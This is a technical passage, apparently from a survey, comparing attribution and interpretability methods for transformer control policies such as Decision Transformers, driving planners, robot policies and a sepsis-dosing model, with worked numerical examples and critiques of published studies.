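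*Embodied Interpretability* uses 100 masks with p = 0.3. One calculation takes 5.18 seconds, about 66 times as long as a single run of the policy (0.079 seconds). The robot in the experiments chooses new actions every 0.4 seconds, so the method is too slow for live monitoring and better suited to analysis afterwards.

### Testing the score on a robot policy

The paper combines ISS with the Nuisance Mass Ratio (NMR), the share of the highest-scoring pixels that lie in regions irrelevant to the task, such as walls, reflections and distractor objects. A high ratio suggests that the policy relies on these regions.

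The test used π0.5 on 41 simulated tasks, 18 of which were in its training data. Each task was run 25 times with each of 5 random seeds, for a total of 5,125 trials. The success rate for each task and seed had a correlation of −0.77 with its NMR, based on the top 10% of pixels, so tasks with more of the top-scoring pixels in irrelevant regions tended to have lower success rates.

This correlation is substantial, but the experimenters tried cutoffs of 1%, 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% and chose 10% because it gave the strongest result. The other cutoffs also gave negative correlations that were only somewhat weaker, so the finding doesn't depend entirely on this choice. A test on new tasks with the cutoff fixed in advance would still give a fairer estimate.

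The effective sample is also smaller than the analysis's 205 points, because the five points for a task are often nearly identical. Success at closing a jar, for example, was 84% with one seed and 88% with the other four. The evidence therefore comes mainly from comparing 41 tasks that differ in many ways. If the objects in a task are small, more of the image is background, which could raise the NMR even for a random map. Small objects may also be harder to handle. Comparing several policies on the same task would separate these explanations better.

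The formal definition of ISS replaces a token with the mean embedding and measures KL divergence, but the algorithm that produced these results blurs parts of the image and measures the squared change in the action. A blurred red cup is still a red patch in the right place, so the policy may still find it. In the comparison by Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues, blur was much further from real removal than the mean embedding was, although they used a different model and amount of blur.

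The meaning of p = 0.3 is also ambiguous. In the algorithm, p is the probability of keeping a cell, so 0.3 means hiding 70% of the image, but the table of settings lists it as the "mask ratio", which suggests hiding 30%. The experimenters chose this setting because it changed the policy's actions least. That criterion favours light masking and doesn't show that the scores are accurate.

The experimenters compared ISS with only two baselines, attention scores and the length of each token's vector. Both came from the image encoder, before the image tokens were combined with the instruction, so neither depended on the action that the policy chose. When the experimenters altered irrelevant regions in three ways, changes in the ISS map correlated with changes in the action at 0.64 to 0.78, compared with 0.49 to 0.64 for attention and 0.33 to 0.47 for vector length. ISS had an advantage here because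 it is calculated from changes in the action. Gradients, integrated gradients and Shapley values would have been stronger baselines.

NMR also requires someone to label the irrelevant regions in advance. The simulator supplied exact labels for every frame, but a real robot would need a segmentation model, whose mistakes would affect the ratio. Deciding which regions are irrelevant also takes judgement. The paper counts shadows as irrelevant, but a shadow can show how high a gripper is above the table.

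In tests by Makowski and colleagues on four navigation policies and 200 decisions, the masking method ISS matched human-marked image regions more closely than integrated gradients did. For three of the policies, 55% to 66% of the top 1% of pixels under ISS fell inside the marked regions, compared with 42% to 52% for integrated gradients. For the fourth, NaVILA, the two methods were nearly equal, and integrated gradients did slightly better for the top 10% of pixels. Agreement with human markings is only indirect evidence, since a policy may depend on something that people consider irrelevant. Makowski and colleagues also found no apparent correlation between how sensitive the policies were to their inputs and how often they succeeded. This does not contradict the result for π0.5, because they measured overall sensitivity rather than the share in irrelevant regions.

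## Attention weights and relevance propagation

A transformer policy computes attention weights every time it runs, so reading them requires no gradients or extra runs. They look much like attribution scores because they are positive and add up to one. In the two-state example, the previous state has a weight of 0.25 and the current state 0.75, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the current state accounts for three quarters of the decision to brake.

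In *Multi-State-Action Tokenisation in Decision Transformers for Multi-Discrete Action Spaces*, Moodley, Thambi and colleagues (2024) trained a Decision Transformer on the shooting game ViZDoom, with a separate token for each part of an action, such as turning or attacking. They plotted its attention weights and found heads that focused on the agent's earlier turns while it went round a corner. Such a pattern can suggest what a policy relies on, but they did not remove the earlier turns to see whether the agent would still get round the corner.

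### What the weights leave out

An attention weight shows how much of a token's value is passed on, but not what that value is. If the car in the two-state example had been stationary a moment ago, the previous state would be (0, 0) and its value would be 0. It would add nothing to F, yet its weight would still be 0.25. Cutting the current speed to 0 lowers F to 3.5 but leaves both weights unchanged. A token with a negative value would count against braking, but its weight would not distinguish it from a token that favours braking.

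The attention weights also stay the same whichever output the analyst wants to explain. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) make this objection for classifiers in *AttnLRP*, since one set of weights would have to explain every class. For a driving policy, the same weights would have to explain both steering and braking.

Larger policies add routes from state to action that the attention weights do not cover. For example, the residual connection carries the vector at each position past the attention step, so the latest state in a Decision Transformer can determine the action even if every head gives that state a weight near zero. The feedforward networks between attention steps can also amplify or cancel what the attention collected. Last-layer weights have a further problem, because they apply to vectors that earlier layers have already mixed across positions.

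### Attention rollout

Attention rollout deals with the residual connections and the mixing between layers. It averages the heads in each layer l to get one matrix A_l, averages that with the identity matrix I to represent the residual connection, and multiplies the results:

Rollout = (½A_L + ½I) × … × (½A_1 + ½I)

Suppose the braking policy had an earlier attention layer in which the current state gave 0.4 of its attention to the previous state and 0.6 to itself. After averaging with the identity, the current position would hold 0.2 of the previous state and 0.8 of the current one. If the final step kept its weights of 0.25 and 0.75, rollout would give the previous state 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.4 and the current state 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. The previous state's share rises from 0.25 to 0.4 because some of its information arrives through the current position.

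Rollout still does not account for the values, the feedforward networks or the choice of output. It also assumes an equal split between attention and the residual connection, although the vector a layer adds may be large or tiny. *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2021) adds that rollout does not distinguish positive from negative contributions, so relevance builds up across layers where it should cancel.

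### Weighting attention by its gradient

Chefer, Gur and Wolf bring in the output by using gradients:

1. Run the policy and store the attention matrix A of every head in every layer.
2. Backpropagate from the target score to get ∇A, the slope of the score with respect to each attention weight.
3. Multiply A and ∇A entry by entry, set negative products to zero and average over the heads. This gives one matrix Ā per layer.
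4. Start with R equal to the identity matrix. From the first layer to the last, replace R with R + ĀR.
5. Read the scores from the row of R that belongs to the position producing the output.

The gradient solves part of the problem with averaging heads. If a head's output has little effect on later layers, the gradients for that head are close to zero and its attention weights contribute little.

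In the two-state example, F = Σ a_i v_i, so the slope of F with respect to each weight is that token's value. Multiplying each weight by its slope gives scores of 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 for the previous state and 0.75 × 6 = 4.5 for the current one. A stationary car on an empty road now correctly scores zero. The two scores add up to F here, but the rule does not guarantee this in deeper networks.

*Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers* (Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke, 2025) describes attention times its gradient as a first-order estimate of what the attention weights contribute, relative to a baseline where they are all zero. Softmax cannot produce that baseline because its weights always sum to one. This explains why the current state scores 4.5, although replacing its features with zeros lowers F by only 4. In the real policy, replacing the features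 also halves the sum of the exponentiated logits and shifts attention to the previous state, whereas the estimate keeps the previous state's weight at 0.25.

The scores can also depend on how an engineer wrote the policy. Suppose each value were 4x + 2y − 4 and the policy added 4 back after the attention step. This would leave F unchanged for every input, because the weights add up to one. But the two values would be −2 and 2, the products would be −0.5 and 1.5, and the rule would set the first product to zero. The rule would therefore give the previous state some credit for braking in the original policy and none in the rewritten one, although the two always act identically. This violates implementation invariance, one of the axioms behind integrated gradients.

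Subtracting the average value removes the arbitrary constant. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang et al., 2026) does this in VTRACE, a method for models that take images and text as input. VTRACE subtracts from each token's value the average value of all input tokens of the same type, then measures how far the remainder points in the direction of the attention step's total output. For the two states, this gives 0 and 1.5 under both versions of the policy.

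Setting negative products to zero hides evidence against an action. When an engineer wants to know why a car braked too late, the tokens that lowered the score for braking may be the most important ones. Running the rule again with −F as the target score would show them.

Decision Transformers need one more adjustment. Chefer and colleagues designed the rule for models where a special token with no content often produces the output, so the identity matrix adds its 1 to a token that nobody wants to rank. In a Decision Transformer, it adds the 1 to the latest state. If the latest state produced the output in the two-state example, it would score 5.5 against 0.5 for the previous state, a ratio of 11. Dividing F by 10 would not change the decision, but the scores would become 1.45 and 0.05, a ratio of 29. The analyst can keep the scale of F from affecting the ratio by reporting the latest state's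 residual contribution separately.

### A heatmap for a sepsis patient

Abdul Rahman, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Empowering Clinicians with Medical Decision Transformers*, adapted this rule to a policy that recommends drug doses for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They took the records of 19,633 intensive-care patients from the MIMIC-III database and divided them into four-hour steps. The policy's input has four parts at each step:

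- **The return** is the final outcome of the treatment. When the policy runs, the user sets it to +1, for survival.
- **The acuity targets** are seven scores for how ill the patient should be at the next step. Six cover the heart and circulation, breathing, nervous system, kidneys, liver and blood, and the seventh covers everything else.
- **The state** contains 5 demographic facts and 38 measurements, such as vital signs and laboratory results.
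- **The action** is one of 25 combinations of doses, with five levels for intravenous fluids and five for vasopressors, which raise blood pressure.

The policy's causal attention gives early tokens more total weight because more positions can attend to them. If five positions each spread their attention evenly over the tokens available to them, the first token receives a total of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 ≈ 2.28, and the fifth receives 0.2. Abdul Rahman and colleagues therefore normalise the scores by the receptive field of the attention, though their method section gives no formula. An early token may score highly because of the causal mask or because the policy uses it, and this kind of correction lowers the score in both cases.

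Their example is a heatmap for one patient's fifth action. The second and third time steps have relatively high relevance, and the liver target has the highest relevance of the acuity targets. This target is the liver score that the user requests for the next step. During training, it was the score that the patient actually went on to have. The patient's current test results are part of the state, so the target's relevance doesn't show that the policy based the dose on the patient's liver results.

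Abdul Rahman and colleagues suggest that clinicians could use such maps to spot recommendations that rest on irrelevant features. That would require evidence that the scores reflect which inputs change the dose, but the paper doesn't test this. A simple test would be to change the liver target, or replace the second and third states, and see whether this changes the recommended dose more than changing low-scoring tokens does.

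### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the target score at the output and divides it among the inputs of each layer in turn, working backwards. For a linear layer that computes z_j = Σ W_ji x_i + b_j, the basic rule is

R_i = Σ_j W_ji x_i R_j / (z_j + ε)

R_j is the relevance that has reached output j. Each input receives a share of R_j in proportion to what it added to z_j. The small number ε has the same sign as z_j and prevents division by zero. If the offset b_j also receives its share, the total relevance stays practically the same from layer to layer, which is called conservation.

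A function with one input and one output, such as a unit's activation function, passes all the relevance from its output back to its input. Although a saturated unit blocks ordinary gradients, it can therefore still pass relevance back to the obstacle that activated it.

The modified gradient of Ali and colleagues holds the attention weights constant and sends all the relevance to the values, which gave 0.5 and 4.5 in the two-state example. The obstacle therefore gets no credit for drawing attention to its own state. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out that early implementations of LRP for transformers also applied its rules only inside the attention blocks, not in the feedforward networks.

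Achtibat and colleagues developed AttnLRP to send relevance through the attention weights as well. When a weight multiplies a value, each receives half the relevance of the product. The softmax then passes relevance back to the attention logits ℓ_i:

R(ℓ_i) = ℓ_i × (R(a_i) − a_i Σ R(a_j))

The calculation for the braking policy has three steps:

1. The products 0.5 and 4.5 split in half, so the values receive 0.25 and 2.25, and the weights receive the same amounts.
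2. The previous state's logit is 0, so it receives nothing. The current state's logit receives ln 3 × (2.25 − 0.75 × 2.5) = 0.41.
3. Adding the two routes gives the previous state 0.25 and the current state 2.66.

These scores add up to 2.91, while F is 5. The missing 2.09 goes to a constant inside the softmax. Achtibat and colleagues justify this by noting that a softmax over N tokens gives each a weight of 1/N even when every logit is zero, so part of its output does not come from the logits. They prefer this to assigning all the relevance to the inputs because, they say, doing so can make the calculation numerically unstable.

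| Method | Previous state | Current state |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Attention times gradient | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| LRP with constant attention weights | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| AttnLRP | 0.25 | 2.66 |
| Attention times value, average subtracted | 0 | 1.5 |
| Zeroing the state | 0.5 | 4 |
| Hiding the state | −1 | 3 |

Every method ranks the current state first, but hiding is the only one that gives the previous state a negative score. The AttnLRP scores are exactly half those of gradient times input, which were 0.5 and 5.324. The two methods produce the same ranking here because the policy has a single attention step and no activation functions. In deeper policies they can differ considerably.

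AttnLRP takes only slightly more compute than a gradient. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies it to transformers that forecast time series, multiplying the input by a modified gradient obtained in one backward pass. The paper then averages the absolute scores over many samples to measure how much each variable matters overall. An analyst could do the same for a policy's state features.

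According to *Revisiting LRP*, earlier LRP methods for transformers ignored the encoding of each token's position, which broke conservation and lost the relevance that belongs to position. In a Decision Transformer, some of a state token's relevance belongs to its time embedding. If the policy brakes partly because it is at step 40 of the episode, that part of the relevance should be assigned to the time step, not to speed or distance.

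A weakness of the equal split between factors is that relevance depends on the order of multiplication. If a network computes q × k × v by multiplying q by k first, the rule gives v half the relevance and q and k a quarter each. If it multiplies k by v first, q gets half. The output is the same in both cases. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) proves that AttnLRP's rules for such products violate implementation invariance, and confirms this experimentally on linear attention, a form of attention without the softmax.

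AttnLRP has nevertheless done better than rollout in a recent comparison. Yuan and colleagues tested both on Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reasons about images in text. They used six sets of questions and ranked either the image tokens alone or the image and text tokens together, for a total of 12 comparisons. When they removed the highest-scoring tokens first, the probability of the model's original response fell faster with AttnLRP's ranking than with rollout's in all 12. When they restored tokens in the same order, the probability rose faster with AttnLRP's ranking in 9, and the three exceptions all involved image tokens alone. AttnLRP needed 87 GB of memory for about 3,000 tokens, compared with 31 GB for VTRACE, which had the best scores throughout. Memory is unlikely to matter for a Decision Transformer with 90 tokens, but it could for a robot policy with several camera views.

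### Attention in a driving planner

Driving studies provide the most direct evidence on whether attention explains a policy, and the two main ones seem to contradict each other. In PlanT, a special token collects information from the vehicle and route tokens, and the planner computes the path from that token. Renz and colleagues scored each vehicle by summing the attention it received from this token over all layers and heads.

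Renz and colleagues tested PlanT's attention scores using the rule-based driver that PlanT had learned to imitate. This driver avoids collisions by finding the one vehicle it needs to brake for. At each moment, they gave it data on only the vehicle with the highest attention score, then compared its driving score with its score when it had data on every vehicle.

The restricted driver kept 96.8% of its normal score. When it saw only the closest vehicle, it kept 29.1%, so the attention scores reflected much more than distance. In one scene, two nearby cars were pulling away quickly, and PlanT attended instead to a slower car that it would have had to brake behind. PlanT also failed in some cases, such as when it gave the most attention to a car close behind and missed the relevant one.

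Renz and colleagues also tested a planner built on a convolutional network. They removed one vehicle at a time from its input and ranked the vehicles by how much the planned route changed. The rule-based driver kept 82.8% of its score with this ranking. The comparison with PlanT changes both the planner and the ranking method, so it does not show that attention is better than removal. Ranking the vehicles in PlanT's input by removal would have isolated the effect of the ranking method.

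Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, tested attention against the planner's own behaviour. They generated more than 80,000 simulated scenes for PlanT 2.0 and removed every object in turn. For each object, they measured the change in planned speed, Δv, and the average distance between the old and new paths, D. The object's relevance was

R = max(Δv / 2.0 m/s, D / 1.5 m)

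An object counted as relevant if R was above 1. The two divisors allow for noise from the order in which objects are listed. PlanT 2.0 gives its objects numbered positions, so reordering them changes the plan slightly. In 99% of cases, reordering changed the speed by less than 2.0 m/s and the path by less than 1.5 m.

They compared three ways of combining attention weights: the last layer only, the sum over all layers and heads, and rollout. For each, they ranked the objects by score and found the first one whose score, divided by the next score, exceeded a set threshold. They counted that object and all those ranked above it as relevant. If the scores were 0.30, 0.28, 0.10 and 0.09, a threshold of 2 would select the first two objects. A threshold of 1.05 would select only the first, since 0.30 is 1.07 times 0.28.

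The last layer alone did worst. The sum found more of the relevant objects than rollout did, but rollout selected fewer irrelevant ones. The table shows the sum's results. Recall is the percentage of relevant objects that the method selected, and precision is the percentage of selected objects that were relevant. The recall figures use a ratio of 1.1, and the precision figures use a ratio of 2. These are the best settings for each measure, so no single setting achieves both figures.

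| Road | Recall, one relevant object | Recall, two relevant objects | Precision, one selected | Precision, two selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, single lane | 98.3% | none in data | 27.9% | 25.8% |
| Straight, several lanes | 90.5% | 48.6% | 25.1% | 18.5% |
| Intersection, single lane | 85.5% | 48.1% | 52.0% | 49.4% |
| Intersection, several lanes | 85.3% | 47.6% | 50.9% | 47.3% |

Attention tended to focus on the vehicle directly ahead. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez suggest that this comes from training, since PlanT 2.0 learned from a rule-based driver that sets its speed based on the vehicle in front. In one scene, attention focused on a car ahead that was leaving an intersection, while another car was crossing the planner's path. A planner may also need information about a car to determine that it is not a threat. Such a car has a large weight and a value close to zero, in the terms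 of the two-state example.

The recall of about 48% may understate how well attention ranks the objects. With a ratio of 1.1, the list ends at the first gap of more than 10%, which will often come right after the top object. A method that selects one object per scene cannot exceed 50% recall when two are relevant. The result is therefore consistent with attention ranking a relevant object first in almost every scene, while the cutoff excluded the other. Counting how often the two relevant objects took the top two places would measure the quality of the ranking separately from the cutoff.

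The two studies can both be right because they measured different things. Renz and colleagues tested whether the top vehicle was enough for another driver to avoid a crash, not whether PlanT itself responded to that vehicle. Their test also does not penalize choosing a harmless car on a clear road, whereas the same choice lowers precision in the newer study. Attention in PlanT may therefore be a good guide to which vehicle a careful driver should watch without reliably showing what changed the planner's output.

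The newer test is also limited by its threshold of 2.0 m/s, or about 7 km/h. A car that makes the planner slow down by 6 km/h counts as irrelevant, so selecting it lowers attention's precision score. Averaging the plan over many random orders of the objects would reduce the noise and allow a lower threshold.

Like occlusion, the test misses objects that are each enough on their own to cause the action, such as two stopped cars, one behind the other. Removing objects in pairs would detect them, but would take 190 extra runs for a scene with 20 objects. When two slow cars block both lanes, removing either one opens a lane, so the test correctly counts both.

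The attention score may also favour steering over braking. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez add up the attention from 2 output tokens that control speed and 20 that control the path, so an object that receives attention only from the speed tokens can rank below one that matters slightly for steering. Averaging within each group first would give speed and steering equal weight. Gradient-weighted attention and AttnLRP remain untested in this setting, because the study covered only methods fast enough to run while the car is driving.

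### Learning which heads to use

Adding up all the heads treats them as equally informative. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, instead learn a coefficient θ for each head from the effects of removing tokens. Their method, AT2, gives token i the score

τ_i = Σ θ_h a_(h,i)

The sum runs over every head h in every layer, and a_(h,i) is head h's attention to token i while the model produces the output. To learn the coefficients, AT2 repeatedly hides a random half of the input tokens from attention and records the log-odds of the model's original output. It then fits the coefficients to maximize the correlation between these log-odds and the summed scores of the remaining tokens.

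Cohen-Wang and colleagues learned AT2's coefficients from 2,000 examples with 32 random removals each, or about 64,000 runs of the model. After that, scoring a new example takes less than half the time of a single run. On three language models, AT2 consistently beat both the average attention weight and the L1 norm of the gradient. It roughly matched a method that fits a separate set of scores to many removals for every new example. AT2 improved most over average attention on Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention worked poorly. Coefficients learned from general instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself.

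The method should transfer easily to policies, although Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested it only on language models. An analyst could take states from recorded episodes, hide random sets of tokens and use the log-odds of the chosen action. For a small policy, 64,000 runs take little compute. PlanT 2.0 has 64 heads, and randomly removing objects from its input would show whether some of them track the relevant vehicles better than the sum does. Each random removal hides about half the objects, so some would hide both of two stopped cars, which removing one object at a time never does.

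AT2 still depends on how hiding a token affects the policy. If the gap left by a hidden state disrupts a Decision Transformer, the coefficients will learn to predict that disruption too.

The coefficients are also the same for every input, so a head cannot count for braking in one scene and against it in another. The braking policy has only one head, so AT2 could only multiply the attention weights 0.25 and 0.75 by the same number. Both states would get the same sign, even though hiding them changes F in opposite directions. A typical Decision Transformer with four layers of four heads has 16 coefficients, compared with about a thousand for a language model such as Llama-3.1-8B, so AT2 may be much less flexible in a small policy.

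## From state tokens to the features inside them

Attention weights and the head coefficients that AT2 learns give each state a single score. An engineer who knows that a car braked because of its current state will also want to know whether the obstacle or the speed was responsible. To find out, the engineer has to trace the score back through the embedding to the state's individual features.

### Passing a token's gradient back to its features

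A Decision Transformer receives the state s only through the token e = W s + b + p. Let g be the gradient of F with respect to e. If feature k rises by a small amount δ, the token moves by δ times column k of W, so F changes by δ times the dot product of that column with g. For all the features at once, this gives

∂F/∂s = Wᵀ g

Backpropagation does this multiplication automatically when the analyst computes gradients with respect to the features instead of the token. If the program divides each feature by its standard deviation before the embedding, dividing the gradient by that standard deviation converts it back to physical units.

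The scores from gradient times input do not match so neatly. Multiplying g by the whole embedding gives

g · e = Σ s_k (Wᵀ g)_k + g · (b + p)

The sum adds up the feature scores. The last term is the credit for the offset and the time embedding, which is not assigned to any feature.

The two-state example has no embedding, but we can add one without changing any decision. Suppose the policy first converts each state into a token with coordinates x + y and x − y + 1, and later steps recover x and y from them. The offset b is then (0, 1), and p is zero.

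| Token | e | g | g · e | Obstacle | Speed | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current state | (2, 1) | (2.662, 1.162) | 6.486 | 3.824 | 1.5 | 1.162 |
| Previous state | (1, 0) | (0.338, −0.162) | 0.338 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.162 |

The current token's score exceeds the total for its features by 1.162. The offset is the same vector in both tokens and contains no information about the road, yet it gets positive credit in one and negative credit in the other. The analyst should list the offset's credit separately rather than spread it over the features.

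In the released Decision Transformer code, the layer normalisation after the embedding makes g · e almost zero. The feature scores therefore add up to roughly −g · (b + p). This total reflects the offset b and the time embedding p, so it can't be used as a score for the state. Each feature's gradient is still correct.

Integrated gradients avoid the problem if the analyst interpolates the states themselves. The offset and the time embedding are the same at the baseline and the actual input, so they cancel, leaving e − e′ = W(s − s′). The token's score is then exactly the sum of its feature scores.

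The length of g can also overstate a token's importance, because it includes the gradient in directions in which the state cannot move the token. If a token has 128 coordinates and the state has 10 features, changing the state moves the token only within a 10-dimensional part of that space. Multiplying g by Wᵀ removes the gradient in the other directions.

### Features that cancel

When a speed score of +3 and a distance score of −3 cancel, the token's total is zero. That total correctly measures whether the state as a whole favoured braking, but it would mislead an engineer who wants to know which features influence the policy, because a change in either feature would change F.

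Adding absolute values prevents the cancellation but favours tokens with many features. A token with a hundred features, each scoring 0.1 or −0.1, would total 10, compared with 6 for this token. Reporting the positive and negative totals separately, as +3 and −3, avoids both problems.

Cancellation can also make a test of the scores misleading. Removing both features together leaves F unchanged, so a method that correctly ranked them at the top appears to fail. *TIMING* shows that this kind of test can rate a poor method whose top features all have the same sign above a perfect method whose top features have mixed signs. It instead removes the features one at a time and adds up the size of each change, which gives 3 + 3 = 6 here.

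### Correlated features and when to group them

Suppose the car has two speedometers, y and y′, that always agree. A token value of 4x + 2y then leads to the same decisions as 4x + 5y − 3y′, so ordinary driving data cannot distinguish the two policies. The first policy has a gradient of 1.5 for the current speed, y. The second has gradients of 3.75 for y and −2.25 for y′, which makes y′ look like a reason not to brake. The speed gradients sum to 1.5 in both policies, so the group's score is more trustworthy than the individual scores.

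Position and velocity are harder because they are related but not copies, and the score for one depends on what the analyst holds constant. Suppose another car is 20 metres ahead and the gap is closing at 10 metres per second. F rises by 0.3 for each extra metre per second and falls by 0.1 for each extra metre of distance. An engineer could instead describe the scene by closing speed and time to collision, which is 20 / 10 = 2 seconds. Raising the speed by 1 metre per second while keeping the time to collision at 2 seconds also adds 2 metres of distance, so F changes by 0.3 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.1. The score for speed falls from 0.3 to 0.1, although the policy and the scene are the same.

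An analyst can choose the description of the input that suits the question. *Time series saliency maps* (Kechris, Dan and Atienza, 2025) extends integrated gradients to any invertible and differentiable change of coordinates. The paper scores frequencies for a heart-rate model and independent components of brain recordings for a seizure detector. The same method could score time to collision for a policy that receives only distance and speed.

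Another option is to derive the directions from the data. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) uses an attribution method that combines the covariance of the observations with the covariance of the gradients and keeps a few input directions. The result does not depend on the coordinates used for the observations. The paper applied the method to functions that help an agent find new regions of a game, and the same calculation would work for F.

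Whether to group position and velocity depends on the question. A group score suits an engineer who asks whether the policy reacts to a certain vehicle, but separate scores are needed to tell whether the car braked because the vehicle was near or because it was approaching fast. Separate scores are also useful before changing hardware. In the second speedometer policy, removing either sensor would badly disrupt the braking, and the group's score of 1.5 would not show this.

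For gradient times input and integrated gradients, the group's score is the sum of its members' scores. For occlusion, the analyst replaces the whole group at once. For Shapley values, the analyst adds or removes the group as one unit.

### Scoring moments and features separately

Even independent features are hard to score when they are spread over time. In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues created artificial time series with 50 features and 50 time steps, and raised or lowered a known block of values to mark each series' class. They trained recurrent networks, a convolutional network for sequences and a transformer, and compared about ten saliency methods on them.

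The methods tended to highlight nearly every feature within the moments they correctly identified, so feature recall was very high and precision very low. The maps were much clearer when the networks received the same data as an image or as one long series with a single feature. Ismail and colleagues conclude that the problem comes from having time and features as separate dimensions, but they leave the mathematical cause an open question.

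Their two-step remedy, temporal saliency rescaling, multiplies a time score by a feature score. Each score is the sum of absolute changes across the saliency map after part of the input is masked, so it measures changes in the map, not in the policy's output. The table shows the procedure applied to the two-state example, with signed gradients as the map, zeros as the mask and feature scores computed for both states.

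| Input | Gradient | Time score | Feature score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current obstacle | 3.824 | 5.747 | 4.648 | 26.7 |
| Current speed | 1.5 | 5.747 | 0.824 | 4.7 |
| Previous obstacle | 0.176 | 0.824 | 0 | 0 |
| Previous speed | 0.5 | 0.824 | 0.824 | 0.7 |

The procedure sharpens the contrast within a state, raising the obstacle's lead over the current speed from a factor of 2.5 to 5.6. But the speed's score of 0.824 comes entirely from changes in the obstacle gradients, because setting the current speed to zero leaves both speed gradients unchanged. If F were a weighted sum of the features, its gradients would be the same everywhere and every product would be zero. Integrated gradients are a safer starting map because a feature's own score becomes zero when the feature is set to its baseline. *An Explainable Neural Radiomic Sequence Model with Spatiotemporal Continuity* (2025)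 uses this combination on sequences of lung scans.

The published gains are moderate. For the convolutional network, rescaling raised the area under the precision-recall curve for plain gradients from 0.331 to 0.399 and from 0.225 to 0.335 on two of the artificial datasets. The maps for other networks, including the transformer, also looked better, except when the starting method was SmoothGrad or a related method that adds noise.

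For 20 states with 10 features each, the full procedure can take 220 extra saliency maps. A variant that scores each feature once over the whole sequence takes 30, but it can't show, for example, that speed mattered at one moment and distance at another.

Later papers mostly criticise the form of the result. *EXCODER* (2026) objects that scoring individual time points may obscure dependencies within a stretch of the series. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) similarly calls the method's output a flat map. For example, a policy may brake because the distance has been shrinking for five steps, and a map of separate cells can highlight the five distances without showing that their trend was the reason.

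### TimeSHAP

*TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) treats the input as a grid with one row per feature and one column per event. It estimates Shapley values for events by replacing whole columns with average values, for features by replacing whole rows, and for cells by replacing individual entries.

The two-state example is small enough for an exact calculation. The table uses zeros as replacements, to match the earlier token scores.

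| | Previous state | Current state | Feature score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Speed | 0.75 | 1.25 | 2 |
| Event score | 0.75 | 4.25 | 5 |

The cell scores add up to the event and feature scores because no more than two cells interact in this policy. In larger models, they may not add up, since a group's Shapley value is generally not the sum of its members' values.

Feature scores are the natural choice for quantities that do not change during an episode, such as a patient's age. Replacing the age in every time step produces an ordinary patient of a different age, while replacing it in only one step produces someone who is 80, then 55, then 80 again.

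A grid of 60 events and 10 features has 600 cells, far too many to calculate exact Shapley values for. Bento and colleagues reduce the number in two stages. They first split the sequence into an older and a more recent part and calculate exact Shapley values for both, which takes four combinations. They merge the longest older part whose score stays below a threshold into one block. Then they give separate scores only to cells where a high-scoring event meets a high-scoring feature, and group the rest. With two such events and three such features, this leaves 13 groups instead of 600 cells.

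In a test on a recurrent network that detects bank account takeovers, merging old events cut the average sequence from 182 events to 33. The scores' relative standard deviation over ten runs fell from 1.71 to 0.98, so they were steadier but still noisy.

In one case of suspected fraud, the network's score was 0.57. The amount of the latest transaction, one of more than 2,000 cells, accounted for 0.21 of the 0.57, and that amount was unusually high. Across all cases, the client's age had a large feature score, and a later audit found more false alarms for older clients. The audit is good evidence that the feature scores pointed to a real problem.

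The shortcut for cells can miss important ones because it assumes that they lie where important rows and columns cross. A feature that contributes +0.3 at one event and −0.3 at another may have a total near zero, and its cells are then hidden in a group. An analyst who suspects this can score that feature's cells separately.

TimeSHAP needs only the model's inputs and outputs, so it also works on a transformer policy. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Irregular Temporal Classification of Multidrug Resistance Acquisition* (2024) extends it to models that give an output at every time step, as a policy does. The extended method explains each output using only the steps up to that point.

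### A gridworld policy

How a state is encoded can affect the feature scores. In *Decision Transformer Interpretability* (2023), Joseph Bloom trained a Decision Transformer on a small grid with moving obstacles. The agent can go forward, turn left or turn right. It earns a reward for reaching the green goal square and loses 1 if it walks into a wall or an obstacle.

The policy has one layer with two attention heads and a feedforward network. It receives only the return-to-go and the current state. The state is a 7 × 7 view with three numbers per square, which encode the object, its colour, and whether a door is open. The third number doesn't matter in this task.

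Bloom removed the layer normalisation, so the output logits are exact sums of the contributions from the state token, the two heads and the feedforward network. With u as the difference between the output weights for going forward and turning right, the state token's direct contribution to that logit difference is

u · e = Σ s_k (Wᵀ u)_k + u · (b + p)

This is the earlier formula with u in place of g. Because this route is linear, multiplying each input by its weight gives that input's exact contribution. For the square directly ahead, the weight is 0.27 for the object code and −0.742 for the colour code.

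| Square ahead | Object code | Colour code | Object part | Colour part | Total | Compared with empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 1 | 0 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.27 | 0 |
| Wall | 2 | 5 | 0.54 | −3.71 | −3.17 | −3.44 |
| Obstacle | 6 | 2 | 1.62 | −1.48 | 0.14 | −0.13 |
| Goal | 8 | 1 | 2.16 | −0.74 | 1.42 | 1.15 |

The direct route strongly discourages walking into a wall and encourages entering the goal. For an obstacle, two large contributions nearly cancel, leaving a total of 0.14. An empty square scores 0.27, so replacing it with an obstacle slightly discourages going forward, even though the obstacle's total is positive. Zero is a poor baseline here because no square in this table has an object code of 0.

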